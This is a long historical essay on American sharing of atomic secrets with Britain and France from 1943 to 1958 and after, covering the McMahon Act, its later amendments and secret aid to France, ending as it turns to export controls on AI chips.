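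Truman replied on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to provide plant designs after the war, and that the language of the November memorandum was "very general". If anyone had told him that the memorandum meant giving such help, he wrote, "I would not have signed". He also thought an arrangement to help build a British plant would be "exceedingly unwise" for both countries. He did not want people to say that, the morning after asking the United Nations to control atomic energy, the two countries had made a private deal to build another plant.

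Truman was right that the Quebec Agreement gave Britain no claim to plant designs in peacetime. His reading of the memorandum is harder to accept. If "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, Britain's special memorandum gave it only what the previous day's public declaration had also offered the Soviet Union. Even Groves, who opposed generous sharing, had sat on the sub-committee whose draft covered the information each programme required. Truman may well have been telling the truth about what he thought he was signing. His own officials were still trying to define "full and effective cooperation" a month later.

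Canada could have broken the tie, since King had also signed. Attlee urged King to take a strong position, and King declined. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, forwarded a Canadian letter that he described as a way of escaping any interpretation. In it, Canada noted only that it had given the Americans full information about its own work and that an American official was permanently stationed at its Chalk River plant. This helps the British case, because it describes a signatory that was acting as if the word "full" was meant literally. But King would not say so outright, so Attlee had to argue alone.

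Attlee tried again on 7 June, six days after the Senate vote. In a long cable, he recalled that Britain had agreed in 1941 to support the American project and concentrate on radar and jet propulsion, in the "confident belief" that America would share what it learned. He said the British had made clear during the drafting that their programme would include large plants. According to the archive summary in *Pages 15-20 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he also mentioned the bill's passage through the Senate and urged Truman to keep the cooperation strong.

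Truman did not answer at once, and eight weeks later he signed the Act. He explains in his memoirs that he could not state any policy to Britain until Congress had acted, and that any bill it passed would clearly restrict cooperation.

### Did the Act break the partnership?

Truman refused to give the British plant information before the Act was passed, so Congress could not have caused that refusal unless the executive was already acting on what it expected Congress to do. By Attlee's account, the Americans told the British as soon as the war ended that the supply of information must stop until there were new arrangements. The committee deadlocked in April 1946, and Truman's refusal came five days later. The Act became law in August, and the Commission it created took over only on 1 January 1947.

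That is possible. Arneson lists the pending legislation among the new factors that officials had to consider after the war, alongside international control and Britain's decision to build its own plants. Officials who expected a secrecy bill might well have hesitated to sign an agreement that it would soon override. But the parts of Truman's April letter that he quotes in his memoirs do not mention Congress, and they give reasons that would have applied with or without a bill. He did not cite Congress as a reason until June. The expectation of a law probably made the refusal firmer, but it is difficult to show that it did more.

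The Act also left parts of the partnership in place. The countries went on dividing uranium ore, and the Combined Policy Committee survived. The British veto over the use of the bomb also survived, because nothing in the Act dealt with it. The countries still shared some information. In 1948 the three governments agreed on nine areas in which they could exchange information within their own laws, although the Americans gave less in these areas than the British wanted.

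The Act's first effect was to make Truman's refusal harder to reverse. In April 1946 he could have changed his mind overnight. His main public reason for refusing was that a deal with Britain would embarrass the talks at the United Nations, and within a year those talks were going nowhere. That would have been a natural moment for Attlee to ask again and for Truman to reconsider, but under the Act Truman would have needed a vote in Congress. Years later Arneson still called the Act "the inhibiting factor" in the exchange of information.

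He might have refused again anyway, because his officials' fear of putting plutonium plants in an exposed country was unrelated to the United Nations. But the Americans had contemplated a full exchange in their draft of early 1946, so a more generous policy was possible.

The criminal penalties affected the decisions of individual scientists and officials, below the level of presidential policy. During the war, scientists could talk about a plant once the Combined Policy Committee had approved the exchange. After 1946, each scientist or official had to consider the risk of prison. The line between the basic science that the Act encouraged and Restricted Data was often unclear, so a sensible person in doubt would keep quiet. This effect is hard to measure because conversations that never took place leave no record, but it must have made American practice more cautious than the Act required.

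The president also lost the ability to trade information for things the United States wanted. In the talks over uranium ore in 1947 and 1948, Britain most wanted plant information in return, and the administration could not offer it. The Americans got most of the ore anyway, so the loss of discretion hurt Britain much more than it hurt them. Such a law might have done more harm to a leader with a weaker bargaining position.

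On balance, Truman and his officials stopped the exchange of plant information, and Congress then made it very difficult for them or their successors to resume it.

McMahon seems to have regretted the result. When Churchill showed him the Quebec Agreement in 1952, he reportedly said, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." His claim has some merit. A single sentence in section 8 could have exempted existing agreements, and the executive could have told the senators that such agreements existed. Groves was the American secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, which treated its papers as top secret, and he appeared before McMahon's committee while it was working on the bill.

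Taken literally, though, the remark is implausible. The country needed some law to take the atomic programme out of the Army's hands, and a secret agreement with Britain would not have changed that. At most, the senators might have written a different section 10. Even this is doubtful, because the Quebec text contained so weak a promise to Britain about plants after the war. The stronger promise was in the Hyde Park aide-mémoire.

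Vandenberg and Hickenlooper's anger in May 1947 also counts against the remark. They wanted to end the British veto and recover the ore, and showed no sign of wanting to restore the exchange of information. McMahon might have felt differently, but he would have needed their votes. He was also speaking six years after the Act, to a British prime minister with a grievance, when it was easy to express a little regret. If the senators had seen the agreement in the spring of 1946, with the spy case still in the news, they might have been even less willing to help Britain.

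## The effect on the country refused: the British and French bombs

Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, six years after Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. France, which was further outside the wartime partnership, followed in February 1960. Critics of secrecy often cite the two cases as evidence that a leader who refuses to share only pushes other countries to build the technology themselves. Defenders reply that refusal slows those countries down. The two sides now have much the same argument about China's response to American chip controls.

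Both could be right, since a refusal might lead a country to start its own programme and also make that programme take longer. The critics' strongest claim is that the refused country would not have built the weapon if the leader had shared. Their case would be stronger if the country decided to build only after the refusal, if its ministers gave the refusal as their reason, and if they would have settled for something less than a national weapon. Their case would be weaker if the decision came first, if the ministers had aims that sharing could not meet, or if the programme continued after the leader relented. A more modest claim is that refusal changed only the cost, speed or character of a programme the country wanted anyway.

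The effect of a refusal also depends on what the leader refuses to share. Plant designs would have helped Britain make a bomb, so sharing them could hardly have prevented one. Only a substitute for a British bomb might have done that, such as American bombs under British control or a promise of protection that British ministers trusted.

### Britain's decisions, 1945–1947

British leaders wanted their own bomb before Truman refused them anything. In February 1945 Churchill read Roosevelt a proposal for Britain to develop one after the war. According to Churchill's record, which Kimball cites, Roosevelt did not object. Attlee came to a similar view within weeks of taking office. On 28 August 1945 he told GEN 75, a small cabinet committee on atomic energy, that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was "an atomic bomb on another great city". On 18 December, according to the British Academy's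 *Chronology*, the committee authorised a reactor to produce plutonium.

This was eight months before the Act, and only a month after Truman signed the promise of "full and effective cooperation". The flow of American information had already stopped, but the British were negotiating for more and had reason to expect it. They evidently wanted the reactor with or without American help. They did not hide their general plans. Halifax told the Combined Policy Committee in 1945 that Britain would set up a research establishment for all aspects of atomic energy, according to the U.S. Department of State minutes. In May 1946 Lord Portal, who ran the production programme, described its progress to the Dominion prime ministers. The Australian foreign ministry's *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* records that he expected considerable research to begin early the next year.

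Few people in London seem to have expected the government to build a plutonium reactor and stop short of a bomb, though in principle it could have. When Churchill said in Parliament in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that "we should make atomic bombs", nobody challenged him. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), a history of the decision, quotes the historian Peter Hennessy's view that an "atomic bias" ran through all of GEN 75's deliberations.

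The most serious resistance was about money. On 25 October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the President of the Board of Trade, argued that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium enrichment plant. Bevin overcame them, reportedly with the words "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." The evidence for the remark is a little shaky. The British Academy's essay *The Nuclear Certificate* traces it to Michael Perrin, an adviser at the meeting, who recalled it in a BBC documentary in 1982. The official minutes do not contain it, and Brown places it in January 1947. Perrin also remembered Bevin complaining about how Byrnes had just spoken to him and saying that no later foreign secretary should have to put up with it. If Perrin remembered correctly, American behaviour did influence Bevin, though his grievance was much more about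 Britain's general standing than about plant designs.

On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers met as a new committee, GEN 163, and authorised secret work on atomic weapons. The committee never met again, and neither Dalton nor Cripps was present. Bevin argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development". The Act was in force by then and the United Nations talks were going badly, so the meeting is the best evidence that refusal pushed Britain into building a bomb. But Bevin was objecting to the American monopoly, which even a generous exchange of information would not have ended unless Britain made bombs of its own.

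Ministers also wanted a bomb because they feared the Soviet Union, and NATO's mutual defence arrangement was still more than two years away. They hoped, too, that a British programme would make the Americans more cooperative. Attlee had told Bevin in November 1946 not to give the Americans "the impression that we cannot get on without them". The refusal was therefore part of the motive, because Britain could use its own bomb to bargain for the exchange it had lost. But Attlee did not try this at once. According to the State Department, the British told Washington only in March 1948 that they had been working on weapons since early 1947.

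### What the refusal cost Britain

Congress could not take away what British scientists already knew. Nineteen of them had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. One, William Penney, later led the design of the British bomb. Another, Klaus Fuchs, worked for the British programme after the war and had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union. According to the UK Government history, American officials knew that men like these made Britain the next most likely country to build a bomb, and did not think helping Britain was in America's interest.

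The British knew much less about large plants, where the Quebec Agreement had promised them least, so Truman's refusal to share plant designs in April 1946 hurt them. British engineers had to work out for themselves how to run production reactors and separate plutonium, although American engineers had solved these problems a few years before. Christopher Hinton, who was in charge of building the plants, didn't altogether mind, because he thought the Act would make the British think for themselves.

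When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he discovered that Attlee's government had hidden a £100 million atomic budget from Parliament. The American refusal to share accounts for only part of that spending, because Britain wanted plants on its own soil in any case. American designs would have saved it some mistakes and time, though it is hard to say how much. Britain tested its first bomb more than seven years after the first American test. The Soviet Union, which got even less official help from America but had the aid of Fuchs and other spies, tested its own only four years after it. Britain's shortage of money probably explains much of the difference.

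Britain then repeated the process with the hydrogen bomb, which the cabinet approved in July 1954. The first test of a thermonuclear device, on 15 May 1957, yielded 300 kilotons instead of the intended megaton, but a second design reached 1.8 megatons on 8 November. One motive this time was fear of the United States. In June 1954 the Chiefs of Staff had warned Churchill that the United States might start a "forestalling" war against the Soviet Union, and argued that a British hydrogen bomb would put Britain "on terms" with both powers.

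No amount of technical information would have removed that fear. A veto over the American bomb might have, and Britain had held one until January 1948. Attlee went to Washington during the Korean War to ask for reassurance about the bomb's use. Brown writes that Acheson had to restrain Truman from pledging to obtain British consent. So the loss of joint control may have done more than the loss of information to keep Britain making bombs.

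When the Americans began sharing weapons information again in 1958, Britain kept its own weapons. It cancelled its Blue Streak rocket in 1960 and agreed in 1963 to buy American Polaris missiles, which it fitted with British warheads. In 1966 Harold Wilson's ministers discussed whether Britain could still count on American cooperation if it gave up its nuclear weapons. They seem to have regarded keeping the bomb partly as a condition of continued sharing.

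### France outside the partnership

The Quebec Agreement's limits on sharing information with third parties applied to France, but a handful of French scientists worked on the wartime project. Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski brought France's stock of heavy water to Britain in 1940, and they later joined the British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal with several colleagues. Kowarski led the construction of Canada's first reactor. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist, worked on extracting plutonium.

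De Gaulle's provisional government founded a French atomic energy commission in October 1945, and most of these men went to work for it. Kowarski helped build the first French reactor, which started up in December 1948, and Goldschmidt's group extracted a little plutonium the following year. France therefore kept some useful know-how even though it had no agreement with the Americans. The commission did not begin as a weapons programme. Its scientific head, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a Communist who opposed military work, and the government dismissed him in 1950.

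French governments moved towards a bomb by steps:

- In 1952 parliament approved a five-year plan that included reactors large enough to supply plutonium for weapons.
- In December 1954 Pierre Mendès France, the prime minister, held a meeting on nuclear weapons. Participants later disagreed about what he had decided, but the commission set up a secret weapons study group within days.
- In November 1956, just after the Suez crisis, the defence ministry and the commission agreed on preparations for a test.
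- In April 1958 Félix Gaillard, one of the last prime ministers of the Fourth Republic, ordered that a device be ready to test in early 1960.

Suez explains this timing better than American secrecy, which had been in place since 1943, more than a decade before France started weapons work. Britain and France had invaded Egypt to recover control of the canal. The Soviet prime minister threatened Paris and London with rockets, and the United States pressed its allies to withdraw instead of backing them. Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, had been doubtful about a national bomb but now supported one. The Americans had refused protection at Suez rather than technology. British ministers suffered the same humiliation but drew nearly the opposite lesson, and within months Harold Macmillan set about repairing relations with Eisenhower.

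### Help for Britain, refusal for de Gaulle

De Gaulle returned to power in June 1958 and confirmed the order for a test. That summer Congress allowed the United States to share weapons information with Britain again, under conditions that France could not meet. De Gaulle resented the difference in treatment, but it cannot have caused the French bomb, because Gaillard had signed the test order in April.

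France instead got the ordinary terms for a NATO ally. American officials sought an agreement that would give French forces enough Restricted Data and classified equipment to train with nuclear weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. When the agreement came before Congress in 1961, the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy compared it to agreements with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy. France had already exploded a bomb in the Algerian Sahara, while none of those countries had one.

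Kennedy did make France one larger offer, on terms similar to those under which he had agreed to sell Polaris missiles to Britain in December 1962. De Gaulle rejected it in January 1963. The offer was less generous than it looked, because France had neither warheads to fit the missiles nor submarines to carry them, and Kennedy wanted the missiles assigned to NATO. Still, de Gaulle objected to depending on the United States at all, which is fairly strong evidence that sharing on the British model would not have stopped the French programme.

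The refusal then became formal policy when Bundy (1964), in *US Nuclear and Strategic Delivery System Assistance to France*, told the State Department that the United States was not to aid French nuclear development. The president chose this policy himself, and it went further than the Act by also covering missiles and computers. American officials worried that a French nuclear force might drag the United States into a nuclear war. They also feared that it would encourage the Germans to want their own force, as GPS Daily's *US secretly helped French nuclear program* reports.

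### Secret help in the 1970s

Richard Nixon reversed the policy. Since the United States could not stop the French force, he wanted some influence over it and a stronger Western deterrent. France asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles in January 1970, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *French Nuclear History*, and limited assistance followed. The political scientist Richard Ullman first revealed the programme in 1989 and dated it to 1973. The History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011) reports that documents published that year by the National Security Archive show it began earlier, in 1970–71.

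Nixon was fairly free to share missile technology, because the Atomic Energy Act did not cover most of it. Nuclear safety talks came closer to what the Act restricted. *Military Relations with France* (Rogers, 1971) set out the rule that the talks could include no Restricted Data. The administration took the plan to the Joint Committee that November, and most members supported it (Eliot, 1971, *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy Hearings on Projected Nuclear Safety Talks*). By May 1972 the rule had loosened a little. Handyside told a British diplomat that the talks would include no Restricted Data that France did not already have (Handyside, 1972, *Status Report on Proposed Nuclear Safety Talks with the French*).

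Warheads were the difficult part. On 24 September 1973, the French defence minister, Robert Galley, met the US Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, in Washington. Schlesinger read him the relevant passage of the Act, which required the president to determine, before the United States gave an ally Restricted Data, that the risk was not unreasonable and that the ally was making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. Schlesinger warned that the Joint Committee would probably be very aware of that phrase. This account comes from a record attached to *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (Scowcroft, 1973).

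The two governments got around this through "negative guidance". French scientists would describe their own designs, and John Foster, a former head of Pentagon research, would tell them which approaches to avoid without describing an American warhead. Galley most wanted help choosing among three approaches to a warhead's primary, the fission bomb that sets off the fusion stage. In return, he offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data.

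The legal distinction was thin, because an adviser who rules out two of three designs has identified the third, and Restricted Data is still secret when an expert conveys it indirectly. Schlesinger thought Washington could "probably" give such advice without running into the legal issue, but called it a delicate matter. Brent Scowcroft, Nixon's deputy national security adviser, reported that the Defense Department was uneasy about going ahead without a formal presidential determination. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, concludes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that Washington may have violated the spirit of the law and at times perhaps its letter.

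Officials added other precautions. Sonnenfeldt (1973), in *Nuclear Cooperation with France*, forwarded a plan that limited the information to American material classified no higher than Confidential, except on Soviet missile defences, and kept the full record in a single file. The administration became more careful under Gerald Ford. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger advised Ford in 1975 not to pursue warhead design or the testing of French warheads in Nevada, because both would need a formal agreement and congressional approval. Kissinger also signed *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, which directed officials to inform the Joint Committee that the programme involved no exchange of Restricted Data.

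Even then, the limit on sharing was hard to maintain. The Pentagon had accepted samples of French material for missile re-entry vehicles and wanted to expose them to an underground nuclear explosion in Nevada without telling the French. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, supported the idea but pointed out that the French needed only a simple confirmation that the material worked, which an enthusiastic official could easily reveal. Kissinger approved the exposure, according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*.

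The programme is good evidence that refusal had been slowing France down. Scowcroft thought the warhead guidance would save the French more time and money than any other item, and Galley said that France needed American help to avoid false starts. But Galley also said that France's basic policy of making everything necessary for its own defence had not changed.

It also gave the Americans some leverage they had not gained by refusing. Nixon had told the French president, Georges Pompidou, that his offer carried no "political price". Less than a year later the Pentagon was planning to slow the work down after a quarrel over energy policy, and in 1975 Kissinger wanted to "dribble this out" to keep control. A new agreement in 1985 broadened the nuclear exchanges and, according to Tertrais, made them comply with American law.

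### Would a more open policy have prevented either bomb?

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime experience | A team at Los Alamos, but little access to plants | A few scientists in the British-Canadian project |
| Decisions | Plutonium reactor in 1945, bomb in 1947 | Plutonium plan in 1952, weapons studies in 1954, test order in 1958 |
| First atomic test | October 1952 | February 1960 |
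| First megaton hydrogen bomb | November 1957 | August 1968 |
| American help with weapons | Open, from 1958 | Secret, from the early 1970s |
| Missiles for submarines | Bought from the United States | Built in France, with some American advice |

Historians disagree about how much American policy mattered. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, argued that Britain had to make a bomb to be sure of having a deterrent. On that argument, an American guarantee might have changed the outcome. But Britain continued its programme even after the founding of NATO in 1949 gave it something close to a guarantee. Kimball regards the Act as "more a symptom than a cause" of the rift, because the Americans never accepted sharing world leadership with Britain. On that view, a more generous law would not have solved the underlying problem.

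Roitto (2015), in *Dissenting Visions*, criticises Gowing for neglecting Parliament, which referred to atomic energy 150 times in 1945 and 1946. He also argues that British officials had more influence than she allowed, and that they steered Attlee's government towards secret cooperation to gain the bomb. If he is right, Britain wanted sharing so that it could build its own weapon, and a more open American policy would have let it do so sooner.

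The direction of the effect on France is less disputed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *French Nuclear Program* (2017) links strict American secrecy to France's independent development, and says that proliferation became part of the national identity. Tertrais also stresses that France remained more independent than Britain in technology, industry and operations. Refusal probably had its largest effect on this independence. Britain got American help early and came to rely on American missiles, whereas France had to develop a complete industry of its own and did not want to give it up by the time Nixon offered help.

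The strong claim therefore fails for Britain's decision to make plutonium and looks weak for both countries' decisions to build a bomb. The weaker claim is well supported, since refusal delayed both programmes, made them more expensive, and made the French force more independent. The policy most likely to have prevented a separate British programme was a joint one, in which the United States made the bombs and Britain received a share. The two governments discussed a similar arrangement after the Soviet test of 1949, but the small chance of an agreement disappeared when Fuchs confessed to spying in early 1950.

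## Conditional permission: the amendments of 1951, 1954 and 1958

Over twelve years, Congress turned the 1946 ban on sharing atomic secrets with allies into a set of conditions under which the president could share them. It amended the law in 1951, 1954 and 1958, each time letting the president share something closer to the weapon itself. Before the 1951 amendment, the Truman administration could offer Britain only what it judged that the 1946 Act allowed.

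### The arrangement of January 1948

No minister or ambassador signed the modus vivendi of 7 January 1948. Instead, at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee in Washington, Lovett and the British and Canadian ambassadors each declared that their government intended to proceed on the basis of the same paper, which the secretaries attached to the minutes. One of the secretaries was Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was spying for the Soviet Union, so Moscow may have learned of the arrangement before most members of Congress did. The minutes are in the same volume of State Department records as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Base Rights for the United States in Return for Military Aid* (1948).

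The Americans mainly wanted uranium. When they planned the talks in November 1947, one of their two stated purposes was to get more ore, according to the U.S. State Department's *Meeting of the American Members of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). An Atomic Energy Commission official later told Vandenberg that some of its operations would have had to close without the deal. The British arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship any of their stockpile, and some of them had to go home halfway through the talks to get the instructions changed.

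In return, Britain got technical cooperation in nine areas, none of which was weapons. In December Lilienthal, by then chairman of the Commission, had suggested radiological safety and chemical extraction, according to U.S. Department of State minutes. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948) gives the eighth area on the final list as natural-uranium reactors whose power would not be wasted.

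This was a poor bargain for Britain if the information was meant to compensate for the ore. Lovett told the Joint Committee that the exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the Americans stood to learn more than they gave. But by his account, the British gave way on the ore because the Americans had convinced them that nobody in the West would be safe if American bomb production slowed.

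The arrangement stayed within the Act because the three governments promised to cooperate only as far as their own laws allowed. Lilienthal pointed out at the January meeting that the nine subjects were broad, and that officials would have to check each topic within them against the law. The American on the new sub-group of scientific advisers therefore could not have full discretion. Lovett said the test for each exchange would be whether it promoted American security "in the terms of the Atomic Energy Act". This was a weak legal basis for discussing power reactors, since Congress had banned exchanges on industrial uses. The Commission seems to have relied on the Act's general instruction to control information in the interest of defence and security.

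In September 1948 the British defence minister proposed widening the exchange to include atomic weapons and listed thirteen topics, from the metallurgy of plutonium to the contamination of ground after an explosion. An American defence official had warned the British scientific attaché in August that Washington was turning against any wider exchange, but Attlee went ahead. Forrestal replied that it was a bad time to press for a decision. The administration could not have agreed to the most important items without a change in the law.

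### What Congress allowed, and on what terms

| | 1951 | 1954 | 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became shareable | Information on treating uranium, on reactors and on producing fissionable material | Information on civil uses generally, and on the size, weight, yield and effects of weapons | Weapon designs, military reactors, non-nuclear parts of weapons, and nuclear material for weapons |
| With whom | A nation that did not threaten American security | For civil information, any nation with a cooperation agreement; for military information, an ally or a regional defence organisation | An ally contributing to mutual defence; for help with building weapons, one that had already made substantial progress |
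| On whose finding | A unanimous Commission, then the president on the National Security Council's written advice | The president, on a proposal from the Commission or the Defense Department | The president, on a similar proposal |
| Notice | 30 days to the Joint Committee | 30 days to the Joint Committee | 60 days to Congress, which could block the agreement |

*Public Law 235*, passed by the U.S. Congress in October 1951, permitted roughly what Attlee had asked Truman for in 1946, help with making plutonium, but under very strict conditions. The Commission had to agree unanimously that sharing would "substantially" promote American security and would not endanger it, so any one commissioner could stop an arrangement. Both the Commission and the president also had to consider whether the other country could keep the information safe. The Joint Committee got no vote, but the thirty days counted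 only while Congress was in session, so that its members would have time to protest or propose a new law.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954) replaced the whole Act. It dropped the unanimity rule and required the president to find that an agreement would not be "an unreasonable risk". This standard was more practical, since almost any disclosure of a secret creates some danger. The other country had to guarantee that it would protect what it received, pass nothing on without permission, and use any nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

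The military part of the 1954 law was for allies that might have to fight alongside American forces with atomic weapons. They could learn what they needed for defence plans, for training, and for judging what an enemy could do. Congress let them know a bomb's weight and what it would destroy, which an air force needs to know, but not how it worked. It withheld even a weapon's size or shape if this would reveal important information about the design of the nuclear components.

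The amendments widened an exception to the general ban but did not repeal it. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* still prohibits exchanging Restricted Data with other nations until effective international safeguards exist, except as a separate section authorises. Because no such safeguards have been established, exchanges are permitted only under that exception.

The executive soon tried to stretch the 1954 law, which allowed exchanges on "reactor development" without saying whether this covered military reactors. The administration read it as covering them, and the Attorney General advised that this reading was sound. Anderson (1956), the chairman of the Joint Committee, wrote to Eisenhower about the disagreement in July 1956. The committee did not mind sharing a small "package power" reactor that had immediate non-military uses, which suggests that it was worried about reactors for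 warships. Anderson accepted that officials had negotiated in good faith. In 1958 Congress settled the matter by changing the words to "civilian reactor development" and writing a separate permission for military reactors.

The 1958 law, which Udell (1976), in *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments*, reprints in full, also changed what happened if Congress did nothing. In 1946 both houses had to act before an exchange could begin. Now an agreement would take effect after sixty days unless both houses passed a concurrent resolution against it. The president could not veto such a resolution, so Congress kept a strong power to refuse. But an agreement that most members did not care about would go through. (The Supreme Court ruled out vetoes of this kind in 1983, although some members of Congress now want a waiting period for sales of AI chips.)

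### The rule of substantial progress

The most unusual condition in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958) restricted help with building bombs. The United States could exchange weapons information for this purpose only with a nation that had "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", and only if the information was necessary to improve that nation's ability to design or make them. The same rule covered nuclear material for weapons and the weapons' non-nuclear parts.

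Congress did not define "substantial progress" in the Act. Britain met any likely definition, since it already had its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. Canada knew a great deal about reactors but had chosen not to make weapons. France had not yet tested a bomb. The Soviet Union had made more progress than any of them, but it was excluded because recipients also had to be contributing to mutual defence.

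Allies without bombs could still get the information they needed to use American ones. Under the U.S. Code's *International cooperation*, this can include some design information if an ally needs it for planning, for training or for making its aircraft and missiles compatible. France's agreement of 1961 was of this type. Congress was not hostile to France as such, since it passed a special law that October to waive the waiting period and put the agreement into effect at once. After the French tests of 1960, the president might have argued that France had made enough progress to qualify for more, but no president made that argument to Congress.

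The rule made sense as a way to limit the number of nuclear powers. If a country could already make a bomb, American designs would give it better or cheaper bombs without creating a new nuclear state. But an ally could obtain the most valuable help only by first building a bomb without it, which rewarded the independent programmes American officials wanted to discourage. The rule came too late to influence France's decision to test, but a government that was still undecided might have taken it as a reason to go ahead.

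### Why Congress changed its mind

The Soviet test of 1949 removed the simplest argument for secrecy, that it preserved an American monopoly, but did not lead directly to a more generous law. Fuchs confessed in early 1950, and Maclean fled to Moscow in May 1951, five months before the first amendment. These spy cases probably help explain why Congress excluded weapons from that amendment and asked twice about the recipient's security. Congress still passed it less than two years after Fuchs confessed, so the cases delayed and narrowed the change but did not stop it.

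By 1954 the administration had a different reason to share. It expected to defend Western Europe partly with atomic weapons, but the law barred it from telling the allied officers who would plan that defence what the weapons could do. The National Security Council wanted allies able to take part intelligently in planning their own defence and to stand with the United States in a crisis, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954*. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, told the Joint Committee in June 1954 that the ban had become "a real handicap" in building allied strength, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Secrets Exchange* reported.

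Atoms for Peace explains the civil half of the 1954 law but not the military half. When Eisenhower announced the programme at the United Nations in December 1953, he proposed that countries contribute nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use, and Congress authorised him to join an "international atomic pool". Many members of Congress also had domestic reasons to vote for the bill, because it opened atomic power to private companies. In *Statement by the President*, Eisenhower (1954) presented those provisions as a way to relieve taxpayers of an enormous cost.

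The timing suggests that Sputnik did more than the British hydrogen bomb to prompt the 1958 amendment. The Soviet Union launched the satellite on 4 October 1957. Three weeks later Eisenhower met Macmillan in Washington and promised to ask Congress to change the Act. Britain's successful megaton test came two weeks after that, in November, though its weaker test in May had already shown the Americans that it was close. Without the November test, it would have been much harder to argue that Britain had earned special treatment.

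None of this would have been enough if the Joint Committee had still been as hostile to British privileges as its leading members were in 1947. Vandenberg had died in 1951, and by 1958 the committee was sponsoring the change. The U.S. Congress' *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958) shows that the Senate version was the committee's own bill, which it recommended without amendment. The committee had also gained something from each amendment, because every new permission came with a duty to report to it or to Congress. A legislature can loosen a ban more easily if it keeps a say in how the executive uses the new freedom.

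### The Mutual Defence Agreement

Eisenhower signed the amendment on 2 July 1958, and the next day the United States and Britain signed the agreement it made possible. Congress was due to adjourn in August and had cut the waiting period to thirty days for agreements submitted during its term, so it clearly had the British agreement in mind. Eisenhower (1958) sent the text to both houses. Neither blocked it, and it came into force on 4 August.

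The agreement repeats the conditions of the American law almost word for word. In its preamble, the two governments say that each has made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons and contributes to mutual defence. They can exchange weapon designs, nuclear material and submarine reactor technology, but neither may give the other a complete weapon.

The 1958 agreement gives Britain a weaker claim to American nuclear information than its name suggests. The American government became free to share such information in 1958, but it was not obliged to. In the version compiled in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024), the country that owns the information decides whether sharing it would be an unreasonable risk. Each side also cooperates only in accordance with its own laws, much as it did under the modus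 vivendi. If Truman's quarrel with Attlee over plant designs happened today, the president could still refuse to share them without breaking the agreement.

For decades, the part of the agreement on transfers of material and equipment expired unless the two governments renewed it, most recently about every ten years. They removed the expiry date in an amendment signed on 25 July 2024.

### Did Congress wait until the secrets were stale?

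One reading of this history is that Congress loosened the law only after the secrets had lost much of their value, and then only for allies. If this pattern is general, a leading country's offer to share its technology will tend to come too late to influence what other countries build.

Congress allowed exchanges on plutonium production in 1951, two years after the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb and one year after Britain's first production reactor started up. It allowed exchanges on bomb design after Britain already had a hydrogen bomb. American designs were still useful to Britain, which soon based warheads on them, but withholding them had lost its value because it could no longer keep Britain from being a nuclear power.

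Submarine reactors are a clear exception. In July 1958 the United States was the only country with nuclear submarines in service. Congress nevertheless let the president share military reactors with an ally that had made no progress of its own, and Britain bought one for its first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*. The information on American weapons that Congress released to allies in 1954 was also current enough that it would have been useful to Soviet planners.

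These exceptions suggest that Congress was also responding to how much the United States needed its allies. Soviet progress both made American secrets less valuable and made allied help more valuable, so the dates of the amendments cannot show which change mattered more. The submarine reactor is the best evidence for the importance of allied help, because the need for a stronger ally had grown while the secret was still worth keeping.

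The other half of the claim is true of military information for most of the period, but never of civil technology. Any nation could qualify for a civil agreement. Udell records that in 1957 Congress also authorised the Commission to supply 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to the new International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members included the Soviet Union. Congress was therefore willing to support a body that included the United States' main rival, provided the material was for peaceful use.

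In 1994, almost half a century after the Baruch Plan and three years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, Congress went further and let the president share some Restricted Data with a country that was not an ally. The data could be shared only for narrow purposes, such as verifying a treaty or accounting for nuclear material and weapons. Under the U.S. Code, the president must find that the exchange would promote the security of both countries, but the recipient need not contribute to mutual defence.

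## Permission by licence: export controls on AI chips, computing power and models

An American company may share AI abroad unless a rule requires an export licence, whereas an American official may share Restricted Data with an ally only if the Atomic Energy Act permits it. Licence requirements cover the most advanced chips if the buyer is Chinese, but very little of what a company might do with a model.

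Congress set up the present system in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which it passed as part of that year's defence authorisation bill. ECRA lets the executive decide which items need a licence, forbid their export without one and grant licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations.

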